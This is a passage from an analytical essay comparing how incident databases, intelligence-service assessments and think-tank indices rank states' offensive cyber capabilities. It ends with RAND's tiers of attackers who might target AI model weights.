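Language also distorts the record. CFR warns that its tracker over-reports incidents in places where English is widely spoken, and says this explains why most of the victims it lists are in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and India. Harry and colleagues have a database of more than 16,000 events, which at first relied on a chosen set of websites and news outlets. In 2025 they added a service that monitors news in over 65 languages, and the American share of recorded victims fell from 48.8% for 2014–2024 to 36.9% from 2025 onward. They think better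 coverage probably explains the fall, though some of it may reflect a real change, since the two figures cover different years. The figures count victims rather than attackers, but a database that misses victims in Asia or Africa will also miss whoever attacked them.

### Missing American and allied operations

American intelligence agencies are among the largest and best funded in the world, and IISS ranked American offence first. In the CFR tracker, four adversaries of the United States account for 77% of operations, which leaves 23% for the United States and 29 other countries. Restraint and skill at hiding operations might each explain part of this.

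The count probably also depends on where the investigators are based. An American operation would typically target organisations in countries such as China, Russia or Iran, where American security companies presumably have fewer customers. An American company that did discover one would have to decide whether to expose its own government, which may be one of its biggest clients. The victims can investigate for themselves, but an English-speaking researcher compiling the count may never see what they publish.

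Researchers have closed some of the gap by looking for missing incidents. Maness and colleagues found more American incidents than earlier collections had, using the same open sources as for every other state. They acknowledge that contributions from people working for the American government, including in US Army Cyber Command, are a source of bias. EuRepoC's founders had similar concerns, and one of them argued in Lawfare that the EU was relying too much on research based in the United States and focused on it. EuRepoC (2026) lists the United States, Britain and Israel among the top initiators for the first quarter of the year. Zettl-Schabath and colleagues describe the second quarter as heavily influenced by operations in the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel. War makes secrecy less important and produces disruption that the victim can see, so these entries are probably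 a poor guide to how much the same states spy in peacetime.

Another reason smaller states are easy to overlook is that few analysts follow them. *Cyber on the Geopolitical Battlefield*, by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, confirms that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea account for most reported activity. But in 2025 the company identified at least 20 groups in 13 other countries, mostly connected with regional conflicts, domestic surveillance or foreign espionage.

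Agreement between the databases is weak evidence that the four leading states really are the most active. CFR drew on the CSIS list when it built its tracker, and all the databases depend on much the same news stories and company reports, so a state that those sources overlook will be missing from every count.

### Counting resources instead

A researcher can avoid these problems by measuring states' resources instead of counting their operations. Craig (2020), in *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain*, a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, did this for 194 states between 2000 and 2017. Anthony Craig also co-wrote the earlier argument that frequent attacks are no sign of high capability.

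Craig's thesis separates latent capability from active capability. Latent capability is what a government could draw on in its society, such as programming skill and knowledge of computer science. Its indicators include results at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics, computer science publications, software companies, exports of computing services and secure internet servers. Active capability is what the government has set up, so Craig recorded whether each state had a national incident response team, a military unit for computer network operations and a national cyber security strategy, and for how long.

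Craig then asked which states acquire active capabilities, using statistical models to estimate how the likelihood of having a military unit or a response team varied with a state's resources and the threats it faced from rivals. Both mattered, since resources allow a state to build these institutions and threats give it a reason to. This plausibly explains why a state like Iran, which Craig examines as a case study, would invest heavily in hacking.

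Craig also compared capability with known incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2016, partly to see whether strong states deter attacks. They did not seem to, since more capable states were involved in more cyber conflict. This may be partly because capable states attack more, but hostility could also drive both capability and conflict, since a state in a bitter rivalry has reasons to create a cyber unit and to use it.

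Craig's first result has an advantage over the four databases because it does not depend on anyone detecting an operation. However, it predicts only whether a state has a unit, and a newly formed office counts the same as an experienced team. The measures of latent capability share the weakness of IISS's focus on the digital economy, because a country with strong mathematics students may employ few of them as hackers. The comparison with conflict relies on incidents from DCID, so it is subject to the same reporting biases.

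### The case for counting operations

Defenders of incident data accept that it is incomplete but think the alternatives are worse. Valeriano and Maness (2018), in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, complain that exaggerated claims based on few observations have overshadowed more measured work on cyber threats. The DCID team disputes the objection that operations are secret and therefore impossible to count. It says researchers can identify and code covert activity, though this gets harder as states try to avoid attribution.

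Counting known operations has merit because they are the only direct public evidence of performance. The data also contradict some popular fears. Of DCID's 433 incidents, 61% were espionage, and none scored above six on a ten-point severity scale, where ten means mass death. Only 2.8%, or about 12 incidents, led the victim to make a concession. Measures of resources could not have shown that states mostly use these capabilities to spy and seldom win concessions with them.

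But this evidence is strongest for individual cases, and much of its value is lost when they are added up. A severity scale grades harm, so copying files from a well-defended company need not score higher than copying them from a careless one. The totals also don't show how often a state fails. Suppose two states each have ten successful break-ins on record, one from 12 attempts and the other from 1,000. The first is more skilled, but the two look identical in a database that leaves out most failures. DCID's team suggests using its data to study success rates, which is possible for the attempts that became public. However, the data omit failed attempts that companies blocked and never mentioned, so even these rates are probably too high, by an unknown amount that differs between states.

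## What intelligence services say about each other

Intelligence services know about some operations that never reach a public database. Many services publish regular assessments of the states that threaten their country. These assessments work as informal rankings of attackers, but the services keep the evidence secret and publish no formula for comparing states.

In April 2026 the Dutch military intelligence service (MIVD) judged that China had probably caught up with the United States in offensive cyber capability. Five years earlier, IISS had predicted that this would take China at least ten years.

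### The Dutch judgement

MIVD's public annual report, *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026), states in a single sentence, translated here from Dutch, that China "now probably stands on an equal footing with the United States" in offensive cyber capabilities. The Record's *China’s cyber capabilities now equal to the US, warns Dutch intelligence* quotes the "probably" (*waarschijnlijk* in Dutch) but omits it from the headline.

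MIVD's main reason is that China's army reorganised its cyber units in 2024 and brought their technical capabilities together. The Record adds that China dissolved its Strategic Support Force and created a separate Cyberspace Force. According to MIVD, the change let Chinese hackers keep adapting their tools and infrastructure in 2025 and respond flexibly to opportunities. MIVD also thinks China can now combine cyber operations with military ones more effectively.

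This explains why China may have improved, but a country can improve a lot and still be behind. To judge that China had caught up with the United States, MIVD also needed an estimate of American capability, and it gives no evidence about that in its passage on China. It may well have such evidence, since the Netherlands is an American ally and Dutch officials presumably know things about American operations that they would never publish.

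Most of the other evidence concerns software flaws. MIVD says Chinese state hackers get specialist knowledge of Western hardware and software from a large network of companies and research institutions. It says they use flaws unknown to the manufacturer and are quick to exploit newly public ones. In 2025 MIVD found several parts of the same army unit competing to find flaws in one type of network device. The Record cites Google's finding that China-linked groups doubled their use of previously unknown flaws that year and remained the most prolific state users of them. Although "most prolific" describes a quantity, this is some evidence of skill, because new flaws are useful against difficult targets as well as easy ones.

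MIVD seems to count espionage as offence. It says that spying plays a leading role in Russia's "offensive cyber programme", and its passage on China covers military operations and spying on defence companies. MIVD's judgement is therefore more relevant to theft than the perceived score in the Cyber Arms Watch, which reserves its upper levels for disruption and destruction.

### How much the Dutch think they miss

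MIVD also estimates that defenders probably detect and then mitigate only a limited share of Chinese operations against Dutch interests. The Record reported that only a fraction of operations are ever detected, which is a stronger claim because defenders may detect operations that they don't mitigate. MIVD does say that detection is often inadequate, but it doesn't separately estimate the share of operations detected.

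It is not obvious how to estimate the number of operations that nobody noticed, and MIVD does not explain its method. A service might discover old break-ins long after they happened, or spy on the attackers and learn about victims who had no idea. The Dutch have experience of the first. In February 2024 they revealed that Chinese hackers had broken into a defence ministry network, and a later investigation found that the same campaign had infected at least 20,000 devices worldwide.

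The estimate also covers Dutch interests of every kind, including organisations with modest defences. In 2025, for example, the Chinese group Salt Typhoon got into the routers of some smaller Dutch hosting and internet providers. The defence ministry did not believe the hackers had got any further into the companies' networks. A company that watches its own systems closely might detect a much larger share of attempts than the national average.

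### Why China comes first

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), published a month before the Dutch report, calls China the "most active and persistent" cyber threat to American networks and Russia a persistent and advanced one. It therefore places China first because of how much it does. The assessment describes both countries' attack capabilities as "premier" without saying which has the better hackers.

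Iran comes third and North Korea fourth, but this order can hardly reflect skill. The agencies call North Korea's programme "sophisticated and agile", and say Iran has succeeded against poorly defended targets and weaker opponents such as Albania. During its 12-day war with Israel in 2025, Iran struggled to defend itself against Israeli cyberattacks or to respond in kind. The agencies also mention a more recent attack on an American medical technology company, in which a group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems, though the group has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

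North Korea gets IT workers hired by foreign companies under false credentials, and the agencies write that its growing use of insiders threatens targets with stronger defences. An employee starts with some legitimate access, so a state may be able to reach a well-defended company without the best hackers. Most rankings of cyber power would miss this because they measure things like cyber commands and technology exports.

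The cyber section of the American assessment does not rate the United States, so its lack of a statement about parity is not evidence against the Dutch view. The section also gives few specifics. According to MeriTalk, the 2025 edition used the same words about China but named Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to gain access to critical infrastructure for use in a crisis. The 2026 section names neither Volt Typhoon nor Salt Typhoon. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the new edition understates cyber risks, though it calls the assessment sharper than the analysis in that year's national security and defence strategies.

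Canada went further than the United States in praising Chinese skill. In October 2024 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) called China the most sophisticated and active state cyber threat to Canada, with a programme whose scale, tradecraft and ambitions are "second to none". The centre was assessing threats to Canada, so it probably did not mean the phrase as a measured comparison with the United States, Canada's closest ally. Taken literally, though, the phrase would make China at least the equal of the United States, a judgement MIVD made 18 months later. The centre publishes an assessment every two years, and this edition appears to be the latest.

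The full text from Communications Security Establishment Canada (2024), the centre's parent agency, covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and India, in that order. Global News' *India is ‘emerging threat’ to Canada’s cyber security* reports that the agency considers the first three Canada's greatest strategic cyber threats and India an emerging one.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described China in its 2025 review as "highly sophisticated and capable" and Russia as "capable and irresponsible", according to The Independent. The description of Russia covers conduct as well as skill. In April 2026 the centre's head, Richard Horne, called China "a peer competitor in cyberspace" and spoke of its "eye-watering level of sophistication", The Record reported. His remark does not necessarily match the Dutch judgement, although it sounds similar. In the longer passage that LBC quotes,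 Horne says that "we" face a peer competitor and does not mention the United States, and a peer of Britain, or of the West in general, need not be the equal of the United States.

| Assessment | States, in order | How it describes China |
|---|---|---|
| United States, March 2026 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Most active and persistent |
| Canada, October 2024 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, India | Most sophisticated and active |
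| Netherlands, April 2026 | No single order; Russia is the greatest threat to peace in Europe | Probably level with the United States in offence |

The Dutch case shows most clearly that the threat a country poses is different from its capability. MIVD considers Russia the largest and most direct threat to European peace and stability and says Russia's ability to carry out cyberattacks is growing, but it compares China, not Russia, with the United States.

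One British statement suggests something other than parity. In May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, called China a science and technology superpower with sophisticated cyber agencies. Fortune (2026) presented the speech as a warning that the West had a narrowing window to stay ahead, which implies that the West is still ahead. But the speech also covered AI, warfare and Russian sabotage, so it is weak evidence about hacking specifically.

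### Shah's argument that China is a peer

Nikita Shah, a senior fellow at CSIS, offers a more detailed argument than MIVD. Shah cites the Dutch judgement in support, so the two assessments are not independent, but also gives other kinds of reasons under the headings of sophistication, scale, stealth and strategy. Some of these reasons suggest that China could succeed at a very difficult operation, while others mainly suggest that it can carry out many operations at once.

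**Sophistication** is the most relevant to difficult operations. Shah lists Chinese break-ins at the US Treasury, the National Guard and the systems that law enforcement uses for wiretapping. Volt Typhoon got into American military installations overseas. Two years after Salt Typhoon's break-ins at American telecoms companies were discovered, the United States still could not say with confidence that the hackers were gone. Staying inside an important network while its owner tries to remove you is a good sign of skill. But Shah also counts access to municipal energy, transport and water systems, which shows the breadth of China's operations more than their difficulty.

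Shah's claims about AI are more speculative. Salt Typhoon's hackers picked out particular people, including Donald Trump and JD Vance, from a huge volume of stolen data, and Shah takes this to suggest that they used large language models. Shah also mentions suggestions that several years ago China built its own version of Mythos Preview, an AI model from the American company Anthropic that can find software flaws. If true, this would give China a major advantage, but the commentary gives no evidence for it.

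**Scale** covers the universities, hacking competitions, militias and companies that supply the Chinese state with talent, a pool that Shah says numbers in the hundreds of thousands. Chinese law also requires companies to report the security flaws they find to the state. Together, these help China run more operations and rebuild them faster than the United States can disrupt them.

Scale can also help with a single difficult target, because more people searching means a better chance that somebody finds a rare flaw. Suppose each team has a 2% chance of finding a usable flaw in a particular well-made product in a year. If the teams work independently:

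chance that at least one team succeeds = 1 − 0.98^(number of teams)

With ten teams the chance is about 18%, and with 50 it is about 64%. The real benefit would be smaller, since teams that search the same product in similar ways tend to find and miss the same flaws. Even after a flaw lets the hackers in, they still need to reach what they came for without anyone noticing, and a thousand less capable colleagues may not help much with that.

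**Stealth** should matter most for theft from a careful owner. Shah describes Chinese hackers entering through routers and similar devices, using legitimate software already on the victim's systems, and hiding their traffic in covert networks. Shah concedes that these methods might not seem so significant on their own, but argues that China stands out because thousands of its hackers use them, which is partly another argument about scale. Shah's account explains why Western governments do not know which of their systems China can reach, but it doesn't establish that China's best team is harder to detect than America's.

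Under **strategy**, Shah argues that China identifies the systems on which Western societies depend and directs its whole cyber programme at their weaknesses. Its latest five-year plan includes the goal of becoming a cyber superpower faster, while American policy is more ambiguous. This is mostly evidence of intent, since a clear plan does not make hackers more skilled. Patience does help against a difficult target, though, because a government willing to spend years on one company can keep trying after many failures.

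Across the four headings, Shah makes a strong case that China can operate on an enormous scale and has at least some very good teams. The case is less convincing as a comparison, because Shah says little about what American hackers can do. Nearly all the examples are Chinese break-ins at American organisations, and their success depends on American defences as well as Chinese skill. A Chinese analyst with access to the victims of American hacking might be able to write a similar list.

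Shah is also inconsistent about who is ahead. The commentary states that China "even outpaces" the United States in offensive capabilities, but then cites MIVD, which judged them equal. Elsewhere Shah warns that the United States risks losing its edge, but adds that nobody should paint China as invincible or "10,000 feet tall". Shah is trying to persuade the American government to reverse its cuts to cyber agencies and adopt a new strategy, and a finding that the United States had a comfortable lead would have made that harder.

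### What only the services can see

The best argument for official assessments is that they can cover some operations and groups that outsiders would otherwise know nothing about. In 2024, the Dutch services identified a Russian hacking group, which they call Laundry Bear, that had stolen the work contact details of Dutch police officers. They made the group public only in May 2025, so MIVD, the Dutch military intelligence service, could take it into account months before any incident database could list it under that name.

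MIVD's remark about rival teams inside a Chinese army unit is another example. Break-ins alone would rarely reveal how the attackers organise their work, so MIVD probably had a source close to the unit. Such evidence partly avoids the problem of detection, because a service that can watch the attackers does not have to wait for a victim to notice a break-in.

Services also handle many incidents themselves. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. The NCSC believed about three-quarters had links to states. Few private researchers could have examined so many of these cases, especially as British officials prefer not to discuss them. The Record notes that British intelligence has been much more guarded than Washington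 about naming such intrusions, partly for fear of helping the perpetrators.

That reply justifies giving official assessments a lot of weight when they describe an adversary, but it is a weaker reason to rely on them when comparing China with the United States. MIVD has good reason to watch Chinese hackers who attack Dutch targets and much less reason to investigate American operations against China. It estimates that Dutch defenders deal with only a limited share of the Chinese operations, and it probably sees American ones even less clearly.

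### Allies, budgets and secrecy

National threat assessments rarely rate friendly states, because they exist to warn about hostile ones. Western assessments therefore usually leave out several countries that other rankings put near the top, including the United States, Britain and Israel. Even taken together, they provide almost no basis for comparing China with Britain, though they provide plenty for comparing it with Iran.

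Agreement between Western services is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Dutch minister of defence told parliament that Dutch services work closely with foreign ones to spot threats early. If the Dutch, British and Canadian services all think highly of Chinese hackers, they may be relying partly on the same intelligence.

Services and their governments have policies and budgets at stake too. In the foreword to the Dutch report, MIVD's director writes that technological and geopolitical developments make it necessary to revise the 2017 law governing the intelligence services. In June 2026 the minister cited threats from Russia and China as reasons for the revision, in answers to written questions from the Dutch parliament's defence committee. Under the revision, investigations of such states would meet the legal tests of necessity and proportionality sooner (Vaste commissie voor Defensie,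 *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2026).

Lexpert's *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026 highlights growing cyber risks to Canada* reports that Canada's 2024 budget allocated $917.4 million over five years to intelligence and cyber operations. The agency that describes the threat therefore works in the field that this money funds.

Dismissing the assessments for this reason would be too cynical. A real increase in Chinese capability would also justify more money and new powers, and ministers can see classified evidence that the public cannot. MIVD's estimate about detection is unflattering to the people responsible for Dutch cyber defence. Still, a service that wants new powers has little incentive to publish a judgement that its main adversaries are weaker than people think, and readers should allow for that.

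The larger problem is that outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The Canadian assessment at least includes notes on its sources, process, limitations and probability terms, but much of the underlying evidence is classified. Dutch members of parliament did not ask about China's supposed equality with the United States, but they did ask about another of MIVD's judgements, that Russia could be ready for a regional conflict with NATO within a year of the fighting in Ukraine ending. The minister explained part of the reasoning but refused to disclose the precise assumptions, because doing so would harm national security. The minister also said that such information was published to raise public awareness and so make Dutch society more resilient.

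MIVD's prediction that Chinese campaigns exploiting software flaws would increase further in 2026 is easier to test, because security companies' figures for the year should show whether they did. Even an accurate prediction would not confirm the claim of parity, since no comparable public figures exist for American operations.

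## Where the rankings agree and disagree

Official threat assessments leave out most friendly countries, so only the think tanks' rankings compare American, Israeli and Chinese attackers on the same scale. The table below gives ten states' overall and destructive capability ranks in the Belfer Center's 2022 index, their IISS tiers, and their perceived scores in HCSS's Cyber Arms Watch, where 5 is the highest.

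| State | Belfer: overall rank | Belfer: destructive capability | IISS tier | Cyber Arms Watch: perceived score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | One | 5 |
| China | 2 | 3 | Two | 5 |
| Russia | 3 | 2 | Two | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 16 | Two | 5 |
| Australia | 5 | 26 | Two | 4 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 6 | Not covered in 2021; below One in 2023 | 2 |
| Iran | 10 | 5 | Three | 5 |
| North Korea | 14 | 8 | Three | 5 |
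| Israel | 19 | 23 | Two | 5 |
| Brazil | 30 | 9 | Not covered in 2021; below One in 2023 | 3 |

IISS assessed the Netherlands and Brazil only in its second volume. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *The impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine*, IISS counts the Netherlands among the world leaders, so it is probably in Tier Two. Brazil is probably in Tier Three.

Only the United States is at the top of every column. Some of the largest gaps are between the two Belfer columns. Australia ranks fifth overall but 26th for destructive capability, while Brazil ranks last overall but ninth for destructive capability.

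### Counting the overlap

As one measure of agreement, the next table shows how many of the states that IISS or HCSS rates highly are in Belfer's top ten for destructive capability, for destruction score (capability multiplied by intent) and overall. It leaves out Indonesia, the seventh state in IISS's Tier Three in 2021, because the Belfer index doesn't cover it.

| Group | States | In top ten for destructive capability | In top ten for destruction score | In top ten overall |
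|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived score of 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| IISS Tiers One and Two, 2021 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| IISS Tier Three, 2021 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Five of the seven states with a perceived score of 5, all but Britain and Israel, are in Belfer's top ten for destructive capability. Seven states picked at random from Belfer's 30 would include an average of 2.3 from the top ten, and five or more only about one time in 40, so the two rankings agree more than chance would explain.

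Most of that agreement comes from the United States, China and Russia. Without them, four states with a perceived score of 5 remain, and two of these (Iran and North Korea) are in the top ten. Four states picked at random from the rest would include at least two in the top ten about 27% of the time, so this overlap is hardly any evidence that the two rankings measure the same thing.

Belfer's ranking for destructive capability agrees less with the IISS tiers. Its top ten includes four of the eight states in Tiers One and Two (the United States, China, Russia and France) and three of the six in Tier Three (Iran, North Korea and Vietnam). That is half of each group, so knowing which group a state belongs to does not help predict whether it is in the top ten.

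IISS and the Belfer Center agree more closely on national cyber power as a whole. Six of the eight states in IISS's higher tiers are in Belfer's overall top ten, compared with two of the six in Tier Three. This makes sense because both set out to measure broad power.

The Cyber Arms Watch is closer to IISS on offence. Its average perceived score is 4.4 for the states in IISS's Tiers One and Two, and 2.7 for the seven in Tier Three. Without Iran and North Korea, the Tier Three average would be 1.8.

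All seven states with a perceived score of 5 are in Belfer's top ten for the destruction score. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Britain and Israel get there through their intent scores, which are raised by public acknowledgements and known attacks. Multiplying by intent may just bring the index closer to the states' reputations.

### Agreement on the United States, China and Russia

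The three projects had similar expectations before they collected data. The Belfer team began its list of countries with the five that commentators most often call cyber superpowers. IISS included four countries because the Five Eyes and their allies already saw them as threats. Voo and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the public hears about the operations of only a handful of countries, naming the United States, Israel, Iran, China, Russia and North Korea. Those six and Britain were the only states to which Faesen and colleagues gave a perceived score of 5 in 2022.

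The rankings share some evidence. The Belfer index and the Cyber Arms Watch both use the Council on Foreign Relations' list of operations, and the Cyber Arms Watch cites IISS on Canada. If the list overstates how active Russia is, both indices will overstate it too.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose three rankings each have an 80% chance of correctly judging which of two states is stronger, and all three choose State A. If they judged independently, and there was no other reason to favour either state, the odds that A is stronger would be:

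4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%

If all three rankings took their answer from the same list, the odds would be 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, the same as from one ranking. The real rankings are between that case and full independence, because their researchers read many other sources and applied different rules.

Two indices can also agree because both reward wealth. Voo and colleagues printed their 2020 overall top ten beside those of two older indices. Seven of their ten states were also in the top ten of the Economist Intelligence Unit's 2011 index, which did not measure the ability to attack. The other three were China, Russia and the Netherlands. The 2011 index covered only G20 countries, so it left out the Netherlands. Only four of the ten were in the top ten of ITU's 2018 index.

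The United States, China and Russia are probably the three strongest attackers, or close to it. The better evidence for this comes from particular cases, such as Stuxnet and the SolarWinds break-ins, and from intelligence services with access to secret information. The three rankings add little, and they don't settle the order. Belfer places Russia just ahead of China for destructive capability, IISS puts them in the same tier, and the third ranking gives both countries a perceived score of 5.

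### Israel and secrecy

Israel ranks 23rd for destructive capability in the Belfer index, but it has a perceived score of 5 and IISS credits it with a significant offensive capability. Secrecy is the obvious explanation. Voo and colleagues noted in 2020 that the Israeli government directs much of its cyber programme covertly, so an index based on public figures will miss that part. The perceived score does not depend on what a government publishes, so secrecy lowers it much less.

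But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the same Belfer index ranks Israel fifth for capability in foreign intelligence, which is no less secret. Several indicators count toward both scores, but the age of a state's national cyber command counts only toward destruction, so a government that organises its hackers differently could lose points without being any weaker. Voo and colleagues also suggested that Israel may lack the economic power and military industry that their index rewards. Lacking these does limit a small country, but it would not stop a skilled team from breaking into a network.

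### The Netherlands and espionage

The Netherlands ranks sixth for destructive capability in the Belfer index, ten places above Britain, but its perceived score is only 2, the same as Morocco's.

Part of the reason is that the Cyber Arms Watch gives so little credit for spying. Voo and colleagues mention that the Dutch infiltrated Russian intelligence networks in 2015. Breaking into professional hackers' systems is good evidence of skill, and it is much more like stealing from a careful company than flooding a website with traffic is. Yet under the Cyber Arms Watch's rules, spying should earn a country no more than 1. The Dutch score of 2 means outsiders thought the country was still developing offensive capabilities.

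The Belfer index ranks the Netherlands higher, in sixth place, partly because its attack counts include espionage even when they are used to measure destruction. A known Dutch spying operation could therefore raise the country's destruction score, but one or two operations would not be enough to explain sixth place. Voo and colleagues also describe the Dutch military cyber units as well staffed, and staff numbers are one of the indicators. High-tech exports may help too.

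IISS assesses espionage as a separate category, and it judged the Netherlands less favorably than Belfer did. Its 2023 volume found gaps in both Dutch intelligence capability and Dutch offensive operations, but gave the country credit for its partners' help. So counting espionage does not automatically move the Netherlands to the top. The result also depends on whether researchers assess the country alone or with its allies.

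### North Korea and national wealth

North Korea's results vary widely within the Belfer index. Among the 30 states, it ranks first in capability for making money through cyber operations and eighth for destruction. It ranks last for domestic surveillance, information control and growing its technology industry. Its overall rank of 14th combines these results, so it doesn't describe either the country's hackers or its economy very well.

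According to a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, North Korea has an outsized influence in cyberspace, even though it has no global technology companies and cannot guarantee electricity for the whole country. A country like this will score badly in any index that gives much weight to industry, defence or diplomacy.

Offence is only one of the seven categories behind IISS's tiers, so a country's tier may not reflect its offensive power. IISS puts North Korea in the same tier as Indonesia and Malaysia, and NK News reported that experts thought this underestimated North Korea's hackers.

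The disagreement would remain even if the IISS assessment left out wealth and defence. According to NK News, IISS also judged North Korea's offensive operations to be of low sophistication and thought that a shortage of skilled hackers held the country back. The perceived score of 5 doesn't directly contradict this, because it requires successful destructive operations, regardless of their difficulty. In 2026 the American intelligence agencies called the programme "sophisticated and agile", which seems to contradict the IISS judgement, but North Korea may have improved in the five years between the two assessments.

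### Brazil and published doctrine

Brazil has a declared score of 5 in the Cyber Arms Watch, based on a single army manual, but a perceived score of only 3. The declared score does not measure strength, and treating it as if it did would place Brazil above China and Israel.

The Belfer index also rewards published doctrine through its intent scores. Voo and colleagues asked whether each state's military documents acknowledge a destructive cyber capability. Brazil ranks 28th out of 30 for destructive intent, even though its manual describes units and types of attack. The Belfer team may have missed the manual or decided that it did not acknowledge such a capability. Either way, two teams searched the same government's publications and came to nearly opposite conclusions about how openly it discusses attack.

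Brazil rose from 15th for destructive capability in the Belfer team's 2020 edition to ninth in 2022. Likely causes are the proxies used in 2022, such as the size of its military cyber staff, and the weaker results of the states it overtook. Doctrine does not explain the ninth place, because the team dropped its separate indicator for published military doctrine in 2022.

### How the formula changes the order

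Researchers combine data in different ways, so their rankings would disagree even if they all had the same data. The following example uses invented figures for three states, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

| State | Known operations | Military cyber staff | High-tech exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Y | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Z | 20 | 60 | 100 |

An index could weight the three indicators equally, or give known operations half the weight and the other two a quarter each. It could also multiply the three figures and take the cube root, which brings the result back to the original scale.

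| State | Equal weights | Half the weight on operations | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 46.7 | **57.5** | 33.0 |
| Y | 53.3 | 52.5 | **53.1** |
| Z | **60.0** | 50.0 | 49.3 |

Each state comes first under one of the methods. With equal weights, Z comes first because of its exports. Shifting weight to known operations reverses the order, putting X first. Multiplying the scores puts Y first because it has no serious weakness, and X last because its score of 10 for exports lowers the product.

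Adding scores lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, while multiplying them mostly doesn't. Which is better depends on how attacks work. Adding is reasonable for attacks on poorly defended targets, where a state with many mediocre hackers may make up for their lack of skill with numbers. Against a well-defended company, a team that can't get in gains nothing from its country's high-tech exports. Multiplying would be better there, but only for things an attacker needs, which high-tech exports are not.

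The Belfer index averages its indicators and then multiplies the result by intent. Suppose one state has a capability of 90 and an intent of 0.3, and another has a capability of 50 and an intent of 0.6. Multiplying puts the second state ahead, 30 to 27. Averaging the two scores, with intent rescaled to run from 0 to 100, would put the first state ahead, 60 to 55.

The IISS and HCSS rules differ even more. IISS in effect judges a state for Tier One by its lowest score, because one weak category is enough to keep it out. The Cyber Arms Watch uses only the highest-rated source. Among the three invented states, Y would rank first by lowest score, with 50, and Z would rank first by highest score, with 100. The difference affects Iran, whose worst categories keep it out of the higher IISS tiers but whose most damaging reported operations earn it a perceived score of 5.

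### Testing an index

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), published by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives standard advice on this problem. It recommends that the makers of an index recalculate it with different indicators, estimates for missing data, rescaling methods, weights and ways of combining the scores, and report how much the results change. A country's rank is meaningful if it stays between third and fifth in every version, but mostly reflects the makers' choices if it moves between fifth and 20th.

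In 2020, Voo and colleagues tried equal weights, which hardly changed their ranking. They also recalculated the capability scores with z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a state is from the average and are less sensitive to extreme values. They say they compared the results with those of their own method but don't report what they found. Their account of the tests doesn't mention removing indicators or combining capability and intent in another way.

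Comparing the index's two editions is a rough substitute for the missing test, because the team changed some of the indicators between them. Among the 29 states other than North Korea, which the 2020 charts omit, the average change in rank for destructive capability was 5.7 places, less than the 9.7 or so expected if the second ranking had been random. Seven states moved at least ten places: Britain, Israel, Estonia, Iran, South Korea, Vietnam and Singapore. The United States, Russia and China took the top three places in both editions.

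Some of the movement reflects newer data as well as different indicators, so this is not a clean test, but it is still a reason to rely less on the overlap counts. In 2020, Britain was in the top ten for destructive capability and Iran was 19th, so the same comparison would have agreed with the Cyber Arms Watch about Britain and disagreed about Iran.

Voo and colleagues also compared their index with ITU's and found the positive correlation they expected, although Egypt, Lithuania, Turkey and Saudi Arabia scored much better on ITU's. This correlation and the one with GDP per capita are weak evidence that the index measures broad cyber power. Neither is evidence that it measures offence, because a country can be rich and well prepared without having any offensive capability.

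A more demanding test would compare the rankings with what happens in practice. Emilio Iasiello criticises the IISS tiers on these grounds in OODA Loop, noting that the United States is the only Tier One state but has suffered some of the most notable cyberattacks. In Iasiello's view, a high rank shows that a country is better placed to practise good security, which does not prevent successful attacks on it. For offence, the equivalent test is whether highly ranked states get into well-defended networks that keep lower-ranked states out.

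## RAND's tiers of attackers and where states fall in them

National rankings rate whole states, but a company that holds valuable model weights has to withstand particular operations. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) therefore sorts individual operations into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and access behind them. RAND designed the scale after interviewing 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies.

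### The five tiers

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Access and infrastructure at the start | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; experienced hackers with no particular target |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
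| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's own access | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
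| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

A state can operate at several tiers. The same government might run an untargeted campaign that counts as OC2, dozens of OC4 operations, and one OC5 operation against something it wants very badly. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that even they seldom mount an OC5 one. Calling China "an OC5 actor" can only mean that it is able to run OC5 operations. Most of its operations will still be OC4 or below, and the danger to an AI developer depends partly on how badly the government wants that developer's weights.

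The budgets are small for the number of people. An OC4 operation has at most $10 million for 100 people working for a year, or $100,000 each, which would hardly cover specialists' salaries in a rich country. The figure makes sense only if the state has already paid for most of what the operation uses. RAND gives the example of a flaw in a popular web browser, which an outsider might estimate would cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one can reuse it for much less. A newcomer with $10 million therefore can't buy the same operation.

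### Five levels of defence

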